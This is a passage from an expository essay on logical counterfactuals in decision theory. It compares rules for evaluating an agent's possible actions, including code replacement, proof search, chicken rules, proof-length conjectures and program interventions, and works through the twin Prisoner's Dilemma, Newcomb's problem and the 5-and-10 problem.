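An obvious way to evaluate an action x is to put x wherever the world program runs the agent or a copy of it, and then run the result. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when a functional agent imagines taking a different action, it imagines corresponding changes in "all and only those things" that depend on the output of its decision procedure. By this standard, a rule can fail by missing something that depends on the choice or by including something that doesn't. They leave open how the agent should tell which things depend on its choice.

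### Matching the text

The narrowest rule replaces only code that matches A() character for character. A reader of *Controlling Constant Programs* proposed roughly this method, which runs the world's source code with each possible action in place of the call to the agent and returns the action with the highest payoff. Nesov replied with the example of world2(), where this rule does not replace the predictor and so leads the agent to take both boxes.

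If an agent in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma replaces only exact copies of itself, renaming one variable in the second player's code is enough to turn cooperation into defection. This cooperation isn't robust by the standard of *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), because it requires the two players' source code to be exactly equal.

The rule is just as sensitive to changes that make a program faster. Suppose a compiler detects that the two players always make the same move, and saves time by computing it once:

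```
def U():
    move = A()
    return PD(move, move)
```

This returns the same number as PD(A(), A'()), but it contains only one instance of A(). Replacing that instance with x gives PD(x, x), so optimizing the world program changes the recommendation from D to C.

The rule gives exactly one F for each program text. It misses some copies of the agent, but it hardly ever replaces something it shouldn't, because the full text of a complicated agent doesn't appear in a program by accident.

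### Rewriting the program first

The compiler's version suggests a wider rule. Before replacing A(), one may change the world program into any program that PA proves equivalent to it. The rule allows changing PD(A(), A'()) to PD(A(), A()), and replacing both instances of A() then gives the cooperative rewrite. But it also allows leaving the program unchanged, which gives the causal rewrite. So the rule allows at least two answers, and in fact it allows every answer.

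The reason came up in a discussion started by reavowed, a mathematician by education who was looking for a way to evaluate actions without supposing anything impossible. A commenter replied that the problem of logical counterfactuals just is the problem of what "replace all instances" means when a subprogram can occur in modified but equivalent forms. The commenter then asserted that two statements about an agent A() and another program B() are equivalent:

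1. PA proves that if A() = 1, then B() = 2.
2. Some program E() is provably equivalent to B(), and returns 2 once 1 has taken the place of every exact instance of A() in it.

The commenter gave no proof, but there is a short one. Assume that both programs halt, and let B() be the world program. To get from the first statement to the second, let E() be this program:

```
def E():
    if A() == 1:
        return 2
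    else:
        return B()
```

The proof in PA that E() and B() are equivalent has two cases. If A() = 1, then E() returns 2, and by assumption so does B(). If A() is anything else, E() returns whatever B() returns. If we replace A() with 1 in E(), the test becomes `1 == 1` and the program returns 2. Any instances of A() in B() make no difference, because the branch that calls B() never runs.

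To get from the second statement to the first, take any E() that fits the description, and call the program with the replacements E1(). E1() halts and returns 2, so PA proves that it does. PA also proves that if A() = 1, then E() and E1() return the same thing, because replacing a call with the value it returns doesn't affect the rest of the calculation. So if A() = 1, then E() = 2, and since PA proves that E() = B(), it follows that B() = 2. (An "instance" has to mean code that runs. If E() also held the text of A() as data, say to count its characters, replacing that text could change the result even when A() returns 1.)

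The proof relied on the fact that PA proves the output of every program that halts. A halting run is a finite list of states. A number can encode each state, and getting from one state to the next is a calculation with those numbers. PA can prove each calculation correct the same way it proves 2 + 2 = 4, by applying the axioms for addition and multiplication until the calculation is finished. Joining these proofs gives a proof that the program gets from the first state to the last, which contains the output. This proof may be enormous, but it is finite. No such proof exists for a program that runs forever, since its list of states has no end.

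The equivalence means that the wider rule fixes F only at the action the agent takes, as the initial definition of a rewrite did. If A() returns C, PA proves that it does, and therefore proves that A() is not D. In classical logic, a refuted statement implies anything, so PA proves "if A() = D, then U() = u" for every number u. Each of these proofs corresponds to an equivalent world program that returns u when D replaces A(), so the rule allows F(D) to be any number.

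reavowed found a formula for the unwanted programs. Suppose A() returns the number a. First make B'() from B() by replacing each exact instance of A() with some other program that returns a. Then consider

E() = B'() + m(A() − a),

where m is any number. Since A() − a is zero, E() is equivalent to B(). B'() contains no exact instance of A(), so the replacement affects only the added term, and the choice of m determines the result.

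In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, let 1 stand for cooperating and 2 for defecting, and suppose the agent cooperates. Then a is 1, B'() returns 2, and replacing A() with 2 gives 2 + m. With m = −1, defecting appears to yield 1, as in PD(x, x). With m = 1 it appears to yield 3, as the causal theorist says, and with m = 98 it appears to yield 100. The trick also works on a world that doesn't depend on the agent. The program `return 5` is equivalent to one that returns 5 + m(A() − 1), so one can make the number 5 depend on the agent's choice to any degree. reavowed complained that none of this reveals anything interesting about where A() appears in B().

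An agent that is still deliberating can't check that E() is equivalent to B(), because it doesn't yet know a. But the rule covers every provably equivalent program, whether or not the agent has found the proof. (The same false dependence can also mislead an agent that searches for proofs, in the form of a spurious proof.)

### Replacing only what is already there

The counterexample works by adding an instance of A() that the world program didn't have. reavowed's repair doesn't allow additions. It takes the world program as written, finds the subprograms that are provably equivalent to A(), and replaces all of them with the constant. Replacing only some would again allow PD(x, A'()) and PD(A(), x).

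This rule gives good results in the cases so far. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, A'() is provably equivalent to A() however its variables are named, so the rewrite is PD(x, x). In world2(), the rule replaces the predictor along with the player, and the agent takes only the opaque box. As reavowed pointed out, if the world program contains neither A() nor anything equivalent to it, the replacement leaves the program unchanged, so nobody can invent a dependence on the agent's choice.

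The condition "provably equivalent" is too broad. PA proves the correct output of every program that halts and never proves a wrong one, so without a limit on proof length, "provably equivalent" means only "has the same output". The rule therefore replaces everything that happens to return what the agent returns.

Suppose the agent's opponent is a program that always cooperates:

```
def Coop():
    return "C"
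```

The world program is PD(A(), Coop()). Coop() cooperates whatever the agent does, so the agent should defect and get 3. Causal and functional decision theorists agree on this. But if A() returns C, then Coop() has the same output as A() and counts as a copy. The rewrite is then PD(x, x), which gives 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperation looks best. If A() returns D, then Coop() has a different output and isn't replaced. The rewrite is then PD(x, C), which gives 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so defection looks best. Under this rule, whichever choice the agent makes looks best. An agent that cooperates gets 2 instead of 3 because the rewrite falsely implies that Coop() would defect if the agent did.

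An opponent that always defects causes the reverse problem. If A() returns C, the opponent isn't a copy, so the rewrite is PD(x, D), where defecting scores higher. If A() returns D, the opponent is a copy, so the rewrite is PD(x, x), where cooperating scores higher. No agent can follow the rule, because the higher-scoring move is always the one the agent doesn't make.

| Opponent | If A() returns C | If A() returns D | Agents that follow the rule |
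|---|---|---|---|
| A true twin | PD(x, x), recommends C | PD(x, x), recommends C | the cooperator |
| Always cooperates | PD(x, x), recommends C | PD(x, C), recommends D | both |
| Always defects | PD(x, D), recommends D | PD(x, x), recommends C | neither |

The rule fails even on the plain version of Newcomb's problem. That program tests whether `A() == 1`, and the numeral 1 is itself a program that returns 1. If the agent takes only the opaque box, the numeral has the same output as the agent, so the rule replaces it too and the test becomes `x == x`. This is true for every x, so both actions appear to pay $1,000,000. Refusing to count numerals as subprograms wouldn't help much, because the world program could use a function called `one()` instead.

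The agent can't apply the rule while it is deciding. The 2010 post *notion of preference in ambient control* observes that the agent's action is provably equivalent to one of the constants, but the agent can't prove which one. So it can't tell whether Coop() counts as a copy until it knows its own action.

### Limiting the length of proofs

The agent's equality with its twin seems different from its equality with Coop(), and the proofs differ too. We can prove that a renamed twin returns the same value as the agent by comparing their source code, without knowing what either returns, but the obvious proof for Coop() has to establish that the agent returns C.

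This suggests counting a program as a copy only if PA proves the equality in a limited number of steps. Suppose the agent takes a billion steps to decide and its source code is a thousand lines long. Comparing the texts might take a few thousand steps of proof, while retracing the decision might take more than a billion. With a limit of a million steps, the twin would count as a copy and Coop() would not.

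In *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, the Correlator, which looks for proofs that two programs are equal, has a limit like this, but the limit isn't fixed. gRR suggested starting with small limits on both simulation and proof, and raising them until the agent has the statements it needs to choose. This handles the always-cooperating opponent correctly, because the agent runs Coop() in a step or two, finds that it returns C, and defects without checking whether Coop() is a copy of itself.

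gRR hoped that starting small would also solve a harder version of Newcomb's problem. Here the predictor has essentially the same source code as the agent but far less computing power, and it predicts that the agent will take both boxes unless it can prove otherwise. The agent is powerful enough to run the predictor to the end. If it does so first, it will treat the prediction as settled and take both boxes, and the predictor, having found no proof that the agent would take one, will have left the opaque box empty. gRR's agent should instead find a proof that its output equals the predictor's "quite early in the process", and take only the opaque box. That is a sketch of how such an agent could behave, without a worked-out proof that it would. It also makes the recommendation depend on which fact the agent happens to establish first.

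A more basic problem with a fixed limit is that the length of a proof is an unreliable sign of whether one thing depends on another. Somebody can scramble a twin's code as heavily as they like, so the proof that it matches the agent can be very long. Once that proof exceeds the limit, the agent defects against its own copy.

But a coincidence can have a short proof. If an agent decides in ten steps, there is a short proof that it returns C, and then every simple program that returns C falls within the limit. Slow agents can have the same problem, because a proof doesn't have to go through every step of the run. For example, a proof by induction can establish the result of a long loop in a few lines. A commenter on *Controlling Constant Programs* remarked that an outside reasoner with more understanding could prove what the agent will do, even though the agent can't.

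The agent's choice also depends on the limit. If the shortest proof that a scrambled twin equals the agent has ten million steps, the agent defects with a limit of one million and cooperates with a limit of a hundred million, though the game is the same. The formal theory matters too, since adding the true axiom "A() = C" to PA gives a very short proof of the coincidence with Coop(). So a limit may be a sensible part of an agent's design, but a rule that contains one isn't canonical until something determines the number and the theory.

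### Comparing programs on every input

Another remedy is to compare the programs' moves across all games. Let the agent take the text of a game, g, as input, so that A(g) is its move in that game. A program then counts as a copy only if it returns the same move as A in every game. Coop() no longer qualifies, because it cooperates in every game, whereas a sensible agent defects in some, including the game against Coop(). A renamed or scrambled twin still qualifies, since neither change affects which function the program computes.

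No program can apply this test in general. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behavior has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. His theorem applies here because only some programs compute the same function as the agent.

A direct argument shows that the problem remains even if all the programs in question are sure to halt. Take any program p, and build an opponent from it:

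```
def T(g):
    if p halts within len(g) steps:
        return the move that A(g) does not return
    return A(g)
```

Here len(g) is the length of the game's text. T always halts if A does. If p runs forever, T makes the same move as A in every game, but if p eventually halts, T makes a different move from A in all sufficiently long games. A program that could always decide whether T is a copy of A could therefore decide whether p halts for every p, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do.

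The definition is still meaningful despite undecidability, and an agent can often prove that a program computes the same function as it does, especially when their code is similar. But an agent that must act at some point has to stop looking for a proof, so it can still miss some programs that are equivalent to it.

The greater objection is that the definition is too strict. Someone who builds a predictor for Newcomb's problem has no reason to make it work for anything else. Suppose it analyzes the agent's code, correctly works out what the agent does in Newcomb's problem, and returns 2 when given any other game. It isn't the same function as the agent, so the rule leaves the prediction fixed and recommends taking both boxes. An agent that follows this advice gets only $1,000, because the predictor correctly predicts that it will take both boxes. The rule could also exclude gRR's weak predictor,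 which has less time to search and so may give different answers from the agent in harder games.

Comparing outputs in the actual game would include this predictor, but it would also include the donor's line, `return 1`. Comparing functions excludes both. The prediction would have been different if the agent had chosen differently, while the donor's output would have been the same, and the rule was meant to detect this difference.

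### Predictors that aren't copies

One could accept the strict test and say that a predictor that isn't running the agent doesn't depend on the agent's choice. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, supports something close to this with an argument about human choosers. A realistic predictor could use statistical patterns based on facts such as a person's age, birthplace and grades. It wouldn't have to be very accurate to create the conflict between the two choices. With the usual amounts of money, people who take only the opaque box do better on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal argues that taking both boxes is rational here because the choice doesn't affect what is in them.

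Neal thinks that predicting a person's choice almost perfectly would require simulating their thoughts. Even causal decision theory then recommends taking one box, because the chooser might be the simulation. On this account, the predictor either runs a copy of the agent, whose output changes with the agent's choice, or is merely correlated with the agent, in which case the agent should ignore the correlation.

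For programs the division is less neat. Take the agent's source code for Newcomb's problem and edit its last lines, so that it returns 1,000,000 where the original returns 1, and 0 where the original returns 2. Call the result amount(), and let it fill the opaque box:

```
def U():
    opaque = amount()
    if A() == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The program amount() goes through the agent's entire deliberation and never makes a mistake, but it doesn't return the agent's action. It therefore isn't a copy under any of the definitions so far. If no smaller part of it computes the action separately, a rule that replaces copies changes only the player's choice and recommends taking both boxes.

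Soares and Fallenstein raise a related case, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the opponent's move depends on the agent's choice in this way, cooperating yields 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average and defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Replacing every copy of the agent gives these averages if the opponent's program consists of a copy of the agent followed by a random flip, but the program may not contain a copy. They also ask about agents that act on an imperfect model of this one, and about algorithms that correlate with it without referring to it. They say a satisfactory theory must account for how supposing an action affects all other algorithms, which they expect to be difficult in general.

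Comparing the two texts line by line is enough to prove that amount() returns 1,000,000 if A() returns 1, and 0 if A() returns 2. The wider rule could use this fact to rewrite amount() in terms of A() and then replace A(), but it also permits the rewrites that contain m. An agent could instead leave the program as it is and look for proofs of statements such as "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000", without first deciding which parts of the world are copies of itself.

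## Can the agent find the dependence by searching for proofs?

Slepnev described an agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. It works in two steps:

1. Go through all the proofs in a formal theory such as PA, up to a fixed maximum length, and record every theorem of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u", where a is an action and u is a number.
2. Find the recorded theorem with the largest u, and return its action a.

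Suppose this agent plays the twin Prisoner's Dilemma against a differently written copy, A'(), and the limit is high enough for it to prove A() = A'() by comparing the two texts. U() is PD(A(), A'()). The agent proves "if A() = C, then U() = 2", because A'() would also be C and PD(C, C) = 2. It proves "if A() = D, then U() = 1" in the same way. The larger number is 2, so the agent returns C, and U() returns 2.

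The two theorems give F(C) = 2 and F(D) = 1, the same values as PD(x, x), though nobody gave the agent a rewrite. The agent discovered that the copy's move depends on its own when it derived A'() = C from A() = C. Soares and Fallenstein count this as an advantage of proof search, because a proof about the outcome implicitly locates the agent, however the environment contains it.

The agent treats provably equivalent worlds alike. If PA proves U() = U'(), then adding that proof to a proof about U() gives a proof of the same statement about U'(). The agent therefore proves the same theorems about both if proof length is unlimited, but with a limit it does so only if the equality has a short enough proof.

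Proof search also handles the cases where the replacement rules failed. Against Coop(), the agent proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3, so it defects. When amount() fills the opaque box, the agent proves that taking only that box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000.

Nesov calls a set of theorems like these a "moral argument" for an action. The example in *Controlling Constant Programs* combines "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" into one statement. Proving that statement justifies the agent in returning 1.

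### Why false premises usually do no harm

The agent takes only one of the actions in a moral argument, so the theorems about the other actions have false premises. When the agent acts on a theorem, it makes that theorem's premise true. If it returns C because it proved "if A() = C, then U() = 2", then U() must be 2.

The danger is that, when the agent cooperates, PA also proves "if A() = D, then U() = u" for every u. But while deciding, the agent can't find a proof that works by following the agent's own computation step by step.

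If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, and the limit on proof length leaves room for a few extra steps, the agent finds at most one value for each action. Suppose it proved both that defecting yields 1 and that defecting yields 3. Together these imply A() ≠ D, so it could prove in a few more steps that defecting yields some enormous number. The agent would then return D, and PA would have proved the false statement A() ≠ D.

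This argument guarantees only the value for the action the agent takes. A reader of Slepnev's post pointed out that an agent that proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 5" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" will return 2 and get 1,000, but wouldn't necessarily have got 5 by returning 1.

The same reader showed how badly an agent can choose if it relies on truth instead of proof. Suppose the world returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and the agent consults a source of probabilities that gives 99% to both "if A() = 1, then U() = 1" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because its premise is false, so the probabilities can't be called inaccurate. PA could not prove the statement about action 1 from the text of U() alone, but some provable statements are just as misleading.

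### Löb's theorem and the choice between 5 and 10 dollars

Write □P for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem, from 1955, applies to any sentence P:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The sentence □P → P means that P is true if PA proves it. According to Löb's theorem, PA proves this sentence only when it also proves P. If P is the sentence 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the consistency of PA, and the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

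In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that wants money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and U() returns the amount it takes. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that spends a long time searching for a proof that taking the 5 leads to more money than taking the 10. If it finds one, it takes the 5. Otherwise, it takes the 10. It seems that no such proof should exist.

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0".

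1. Suppose PA proves P. Then the agent's search succeeds, so A() = 5.
2. U() returns what the agent takes, so U() = 5, and the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its premise is false.
4. Therefore, if PA proves P, then P is true. All of this follows from the code, so PA proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent finds the proof and takes the 5. The proof is valid and P is true, but the proof is spurious. Taking the 10 "yields 0" only because the agent doesn't take it, and the agent doesn't take it because of the proof. Since the search has a limit, step 1 needs a proof of P that fits within it. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length applies when the limit is high enough. A longer search doesn't help, since it only makes it more certain that the agent will find the spurious proof.

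Demski and Garrabrant admit that the design is lopsided, because the agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 by default. If the agent instead searched proofs from shortest to longest and acted on the first complete comparison of the two bills, it would take the 10, because very short proofs show what each bill is worth.

But spurious proofs can also be short. In *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher* (2012), Slepnev constructed an agent that accepts any valid proof that some action is best. A separate program supplies the proofs, and it searches only for a proof that the action worth 5 is best. By Löb's theorem it finds one, so the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10. One reader observed that this program differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring the natural proofs.

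Slepnev worried that an agent could end up with such a search by accident. Suppose U() does a long calculation before returning 10. A natural proof that 10 is available has to go through the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have shorter proofs might therefore find the spurious one first. If the calculation ended in 0 instead, the agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof.

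In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) pointed out that we can't always infer from the existence of a proof that the agent will find it. That inference requires information about the order in which the agent searches. Benson-Tilsen's agents have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program halts. The oracle can also determine whether a theorem has a proof, because a program that searches for the proof halts only if one exists.

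For each action, such an agent goes through the possible outcomes in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves would follow from the action. Suppose it checks 0 first for taking the 10, and 5 first for taking the 5. If PA proves A() ≠ 10, then it also proves "if A() = 10, then U() = 0", so the agent records 0 for taking the 10. It records 5 for taking the 5, so it takes the 5. Therefore, if PA proves A() ≠ 10, then A() ≠ 10 is true, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove it. If the agent checked 10 first for taking the 10, the argument would fail, because the same assumption would lead it to record 10 and take the 10.

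### Keeping spurious proofs out

One remedy is for the agent to take any action that it can prove it won't take. Nesov proposed this rule, and Slepnev used it in the agent of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*:

1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a number u such that PA proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If there is no such number for some action, give up.
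3. Return the action with the highest u.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe. If PA proved A() ≠ a, the agent would take an action that PA had proved it wouldn't take. A sound theory can't prove such a statement, so the first step never takes effect. PA also proves at most one value for each action, because two different values would imply that the agent doesn't take it. In the 5-and-10 problem, "if A() = 10, then U() = 10" follows from the code of U() alone, so PA can't also prove that taking the 10 yields 0, and the agent takes the 10.

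If PA proves an outcome for every action, the agent takes the action with the best proved outcome. The proofs then determine a single rewrite F, which is PD(x, x) in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. However, F is canonical only relative to PA. A stronger theory that includes the soundness of PA as an axiom can prove which action the agent takes, and therefore proves every value for the other actions.

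One could also hide the agent's action from PA by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA can't analyze. A comment on Slepnev's post notes that this would require finding every instance of the agent in the world, which was the original problem. An agent that follows the rule makes its own action unprovable, so nobody has to find its copies.

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. An agent that uses probabilities could follow a similar rule and immediately take any action that has probability zero, but this may ensure only that every action has an infinitesimal probability.

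Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that gets the same protection from the order of its search. It starts with the best outcome and checks, for each action, whether PA proves that the action leads to that outcome. It then moves on to the next best outcome, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, it finds no proof that either move yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action, which is impossible because PA is sound, or another action that PA proves leads to the best outcome, in which case it would get that outcome. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for agents like those above, checking every action for the best possible outcome first is the only search order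 that guarantees the best result.

This protection works only when the agent analyzes itself. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always returns Low, in a world where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. If the search considers Med before High, it reports that Med is best, because PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, and therefore that Med would yield 3. So provable implication isn't a general account of what would have happened if a program had returned something else.

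An agent without an oracle has to limit its proof search, so it may miss the natural proofs. Slepnev also objects that the limit is a "magic constant" that can't be derived from the world program. According to a comment on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012), the oracle was introduced mainly to remove this limit.

The agent could also avoid comparing actions. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013), considers an agent that takes any action it can prove to be good enough, for example one that yields at least $7. It needs only one theorem, "if A() = 10, then U() ≥ 7", and acting on it makes its premise true. A spurious theorem about another action can't mislead the agent. But the problem returns if the agent has a default action and departs from it only for something provably better. It then needs a theorem about the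 default, and departing from the default makes that theorem's premise false.

Many people suggest adding a little randomness, so that no action is impossible. A commenter on Slepnev's post about malicious proof searchers objects that all the agent's copies would have to make the same random choice. If they randomize separately, the agent ends up with something like causal decision theory. Linking their choices amounts to telling the agent where its copies are. Randomness can also give unreasonable answers. Demski and Garrabrant show this with an agent that would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to have bad consequences, but the damage would cause them, not the path.

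### When more proving power hurts

Even without spurious proofs, an agent can lose by being able to prove too much. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, which Drescher described, an agent in Newcomb's problem has enough computing power to work out what its predictor did. gRR's weak predictor was a case of this. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two exact versions, using PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound.

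In one version, the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length. If it proves that the agent will take only the opaque box, it puts the million in that box; otherwise it leaves the box empty. The agent searches PA proofs without any limit, starting from the best outcome.

Because the predictor's search is finite, PA can prove its result and therefore what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the box is empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better, so it takes both. This argument can be written as a short ZFC proof that the agent takes both boxes. The predictor finds that proof and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

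The other version swaps the two searches. The predictor now searches all proofs in PA, while the agent searches only ZFC proofs up to a fixed length, so the agent can't reproduce the predictor's search. But ZFC has a short proof that the predictor fills the opaque box exactly when the agent takes only that box, because PA proves nothing false and can reproduce the agent's finite search. The agent therefore proves that taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000, so it takes only that box and gets the money.

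One commenter argued that taking both boxes could be right in the losing version, since the agent's theory can't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that taking only the opaque box yields nothing rather than $1,000,000. The rule against proved inaction doesn't address this, because the proof relies on the fact that the box is empty rather than on a proof that the agent takes both.

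Wei Dai described a similar problem for the Prisoner's Dilemma in a 2011 note included in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. One player has 10^100 steps to decide, and the other has vastly more. While working out the consequences of each move, the second player is likely to simulate the first player to the end. The first player's move then looks fixed, and defection is the better response to any fixed move.

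Suppose the predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes that it will take both boxes if it hasn't finished by then. If a short proof shows that the prediction will match the choice, the agent can find that proof and decide within N steps. But if N has no short description, the world program needs about log N symbols to specify N, and any proof about the program has to include them. Trying every proof of that length takes more than N steps, so the agent finishes too late.

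### What fixed points settle

Provability logic studies what follows from the general properties of □, without the details of arithmetic. One can describe an agent in this logic with a formula that specifies when the agent takes each action, in terms of what PA proves about the agent and the world.

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, let p stand for "the agent cooperates", and let the agent search from the best outcome down, asking about C before D. Since the moves match, U() is never 3. "If the agent cooperates, then U() = 3" is therefore equivalent to "the agent doesn't cooperate", and likewise for defecting. So the agent cooperates if PA proves that it doesn't. Failing that, it defects if PA proves that it cooperates. Otherwise it moves on to the outcome 2, proves that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates. In symbols,

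p ↔ □¬p ∨ ¬□p.

This defines p in terms of itself. By the fixed-point theorem of provability logic, if p appears on the right only inside □, the equation still has a solution that doesn't mention p, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. For example, p ↔ □p makes p provable, by Löb's theorem, and the solution of p ↔ ¬□p is that PA is consistent. For the agent in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the solution is "if PA proves that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent". This is true, because PA is sound and so doesn't prove its own inconsistency. The agent therefore cooperates, although PA can't prove this.

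Uniqueness means that two programmers who implement the same formulas in different ways will get agents that provably take the same actions. It determines what the agent and the world do, but not what U() would have been if the agent had defected.

PA proves "if A() = D, then U() = 1", but not "if A() = D, then U() = 3". *Provability counterfactuals vs three* (2015) discusses a definition based on this difference, under which y is a counterfactual consequence of x if PA proves that x implies y. This would give F(D) = 1, as in PD(x, x). But the definition fails when PA can prove what the agent does, because every statement then counts as a consequence of any action the agent doesn't take.

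### Do shorter proofs identify the right counterfactuals?

Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could make up for this. Suppose that the shortest proof of "if x, then y" is much shorter than any proof of "if x, then not y". The conjecture is that y is then a genuine counterfactual consequence of x, meaning that y really would have been true if x had been. The conjecture is informal, because it doesn't define "genuine" or "much shorter", or specify a system for measuring proofs. It also gives only a sufficient condition.

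Choosing the rewrite whose result has the shorter proof is an appealing rule. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, proving that defecting yields 1 takes only a comparison of the two programs, while proving that it yields 3 seems to require retracing the agent's decision to cooperate. The rule therefore gives PD(x, x). Against Coop(), it correctly gives 3 for defecting. Because the rule compares the two proof lengths with each other, it doesn't need a fixed limit on proof length.

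The participants in the workshop where Garrabrant proposed it thought that it couldn't be right, and nicknamed it the "Trolljecture" after failing to find a good counterexample. Sam Eisenstat then found one, presented in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The world and the agent are:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA is consistent:
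            return 10
        else:
            return 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

Action 2 always yields 5, so the agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that action 1 yields 10. PA is consistent, so it seems clear that the agent would get 10 by taking action 1.

But PA proves that the agent would get 0 if it returned 1. Suppose that A() = 1. The agent returns 1 only if PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10". PA can check that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent returns 1, and therefore that U() = 10. The program returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so U() = 0. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 0".

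PA has a short proof of "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" but no proof of the opposite, "if A() = 1, then U() ≠ 0". Together the two statements would imply A() ≠ 1. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything and the agent returns 1, so by proving A() ≠ 1, PA would prove its own consistency, which it can't do. The agent in fact takes action 2 and gets 5. According to the conjecture, if it had taken action 1, it would really have got 0, and PA would have been inconsistent.

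The spurious proofs in the 5-and-10 problem rely on a proof that the agent doesn't take the action. PA has no such proof here, so this proof isn't that kind.

The counterexample holds even if PA can also prove that action 1 yields 10. If the agent searches only proofs of up to n steps, PA can prove A() ≠ 1 by tracing the agent's computation, and it follows that action 1 yields 10. That proof must be longer than n steps, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only in proportion to log n.

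Even if counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows, PA's inability to rule out its own inconsistency doesn't justify the answer 0. It would be a reason to leave the outcome open between 0 and 10, but PA proves 0. Eisenstat attributes the problem to backward reasoning in the proof, from the action to the search that caused it. Pearl's interventions rule out such reasoning, but logic has no good equivalent yet.

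*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the conjecture by adding axioms. For a set of axioms S, let d(P) be the length of the shortest proof of P from S. The counterfactual probability of P is then

d(¬P) / (d(¬P) + d(P)),

which is close to 1 if P is much easier to prove than its negation. The axioms may contradict each other. If the shortest proof of a contradiction has length N, every probability lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2). One can therefore be fairly confident about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, since refuting that supposition takes a long proof, but not about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3.

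In Eisenstat's example, let S consist of PA, the axiom that PA is consistent, and A() = 1. Reading the code of U() is then enough to prove U() = 10. The proof of U() = 0 seems to be longer, because it needs Gödel's theorem. The revised rule therefore gives the correct value, 10.

Eisenstat found a counterexample to a version of this rule that adds the soundness of PA to the axioms, not just its consistency. Let X be an arithmetical statement that is unrelated to the agent and hard to prove or refute. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and action b yields 5. The agent takes a only if it finds a short proof that a yields 10. No such proof exists, so it takes b.

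If we add the axiom that the agent takes a, then the agent must have found a short proof that a yields 10, and since PA is sound, a does yield 10. This argument is short, while a proof that a yields 0 would have to refute X. The rule therefore reports 10 even if X is false, in which case taking a would have yielded 0.

One reader was not convinced and still considered proof length the best available candidate. To this reader, some reasoning from an action back to mathematical facts seemed necessary to handle algorithms that are logically related to the agent's but aren't copies of it. *Counterfactual Induction* later developed the approach with a variant of logical induction that uses proof length to give well-defined answers about impossible worlds.

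## Can the structure or length of the code single out one rewrite?

Proof search uses the text of U() only as a source of theorems. But programs that return the same number can compute it in different steps, and those steps seem to show what depends on what. In the line `b = a`, for example, b gets its value from a, not the other way round.

### Holding a variable fixed

Icard (2017), in *From Programs to Causal Models*, defines what it means to set some variables in a running program and let the rest follow. A program is a list of instructions that change the values of some variables until it halts. An intervention chooses some of these variables and a value for each, which gives a new program. The new program starts by setting those variables to their chosen values, then runs the old instructions but ignores any attempt to change those variables. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional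 Logic of Simulation Models*, use the same definition to study the logic of "if this were so, that would be so".

As with W(s), this requires no impossible suppositions. Once someone has named the variable, a mechanical procedure does the rest.

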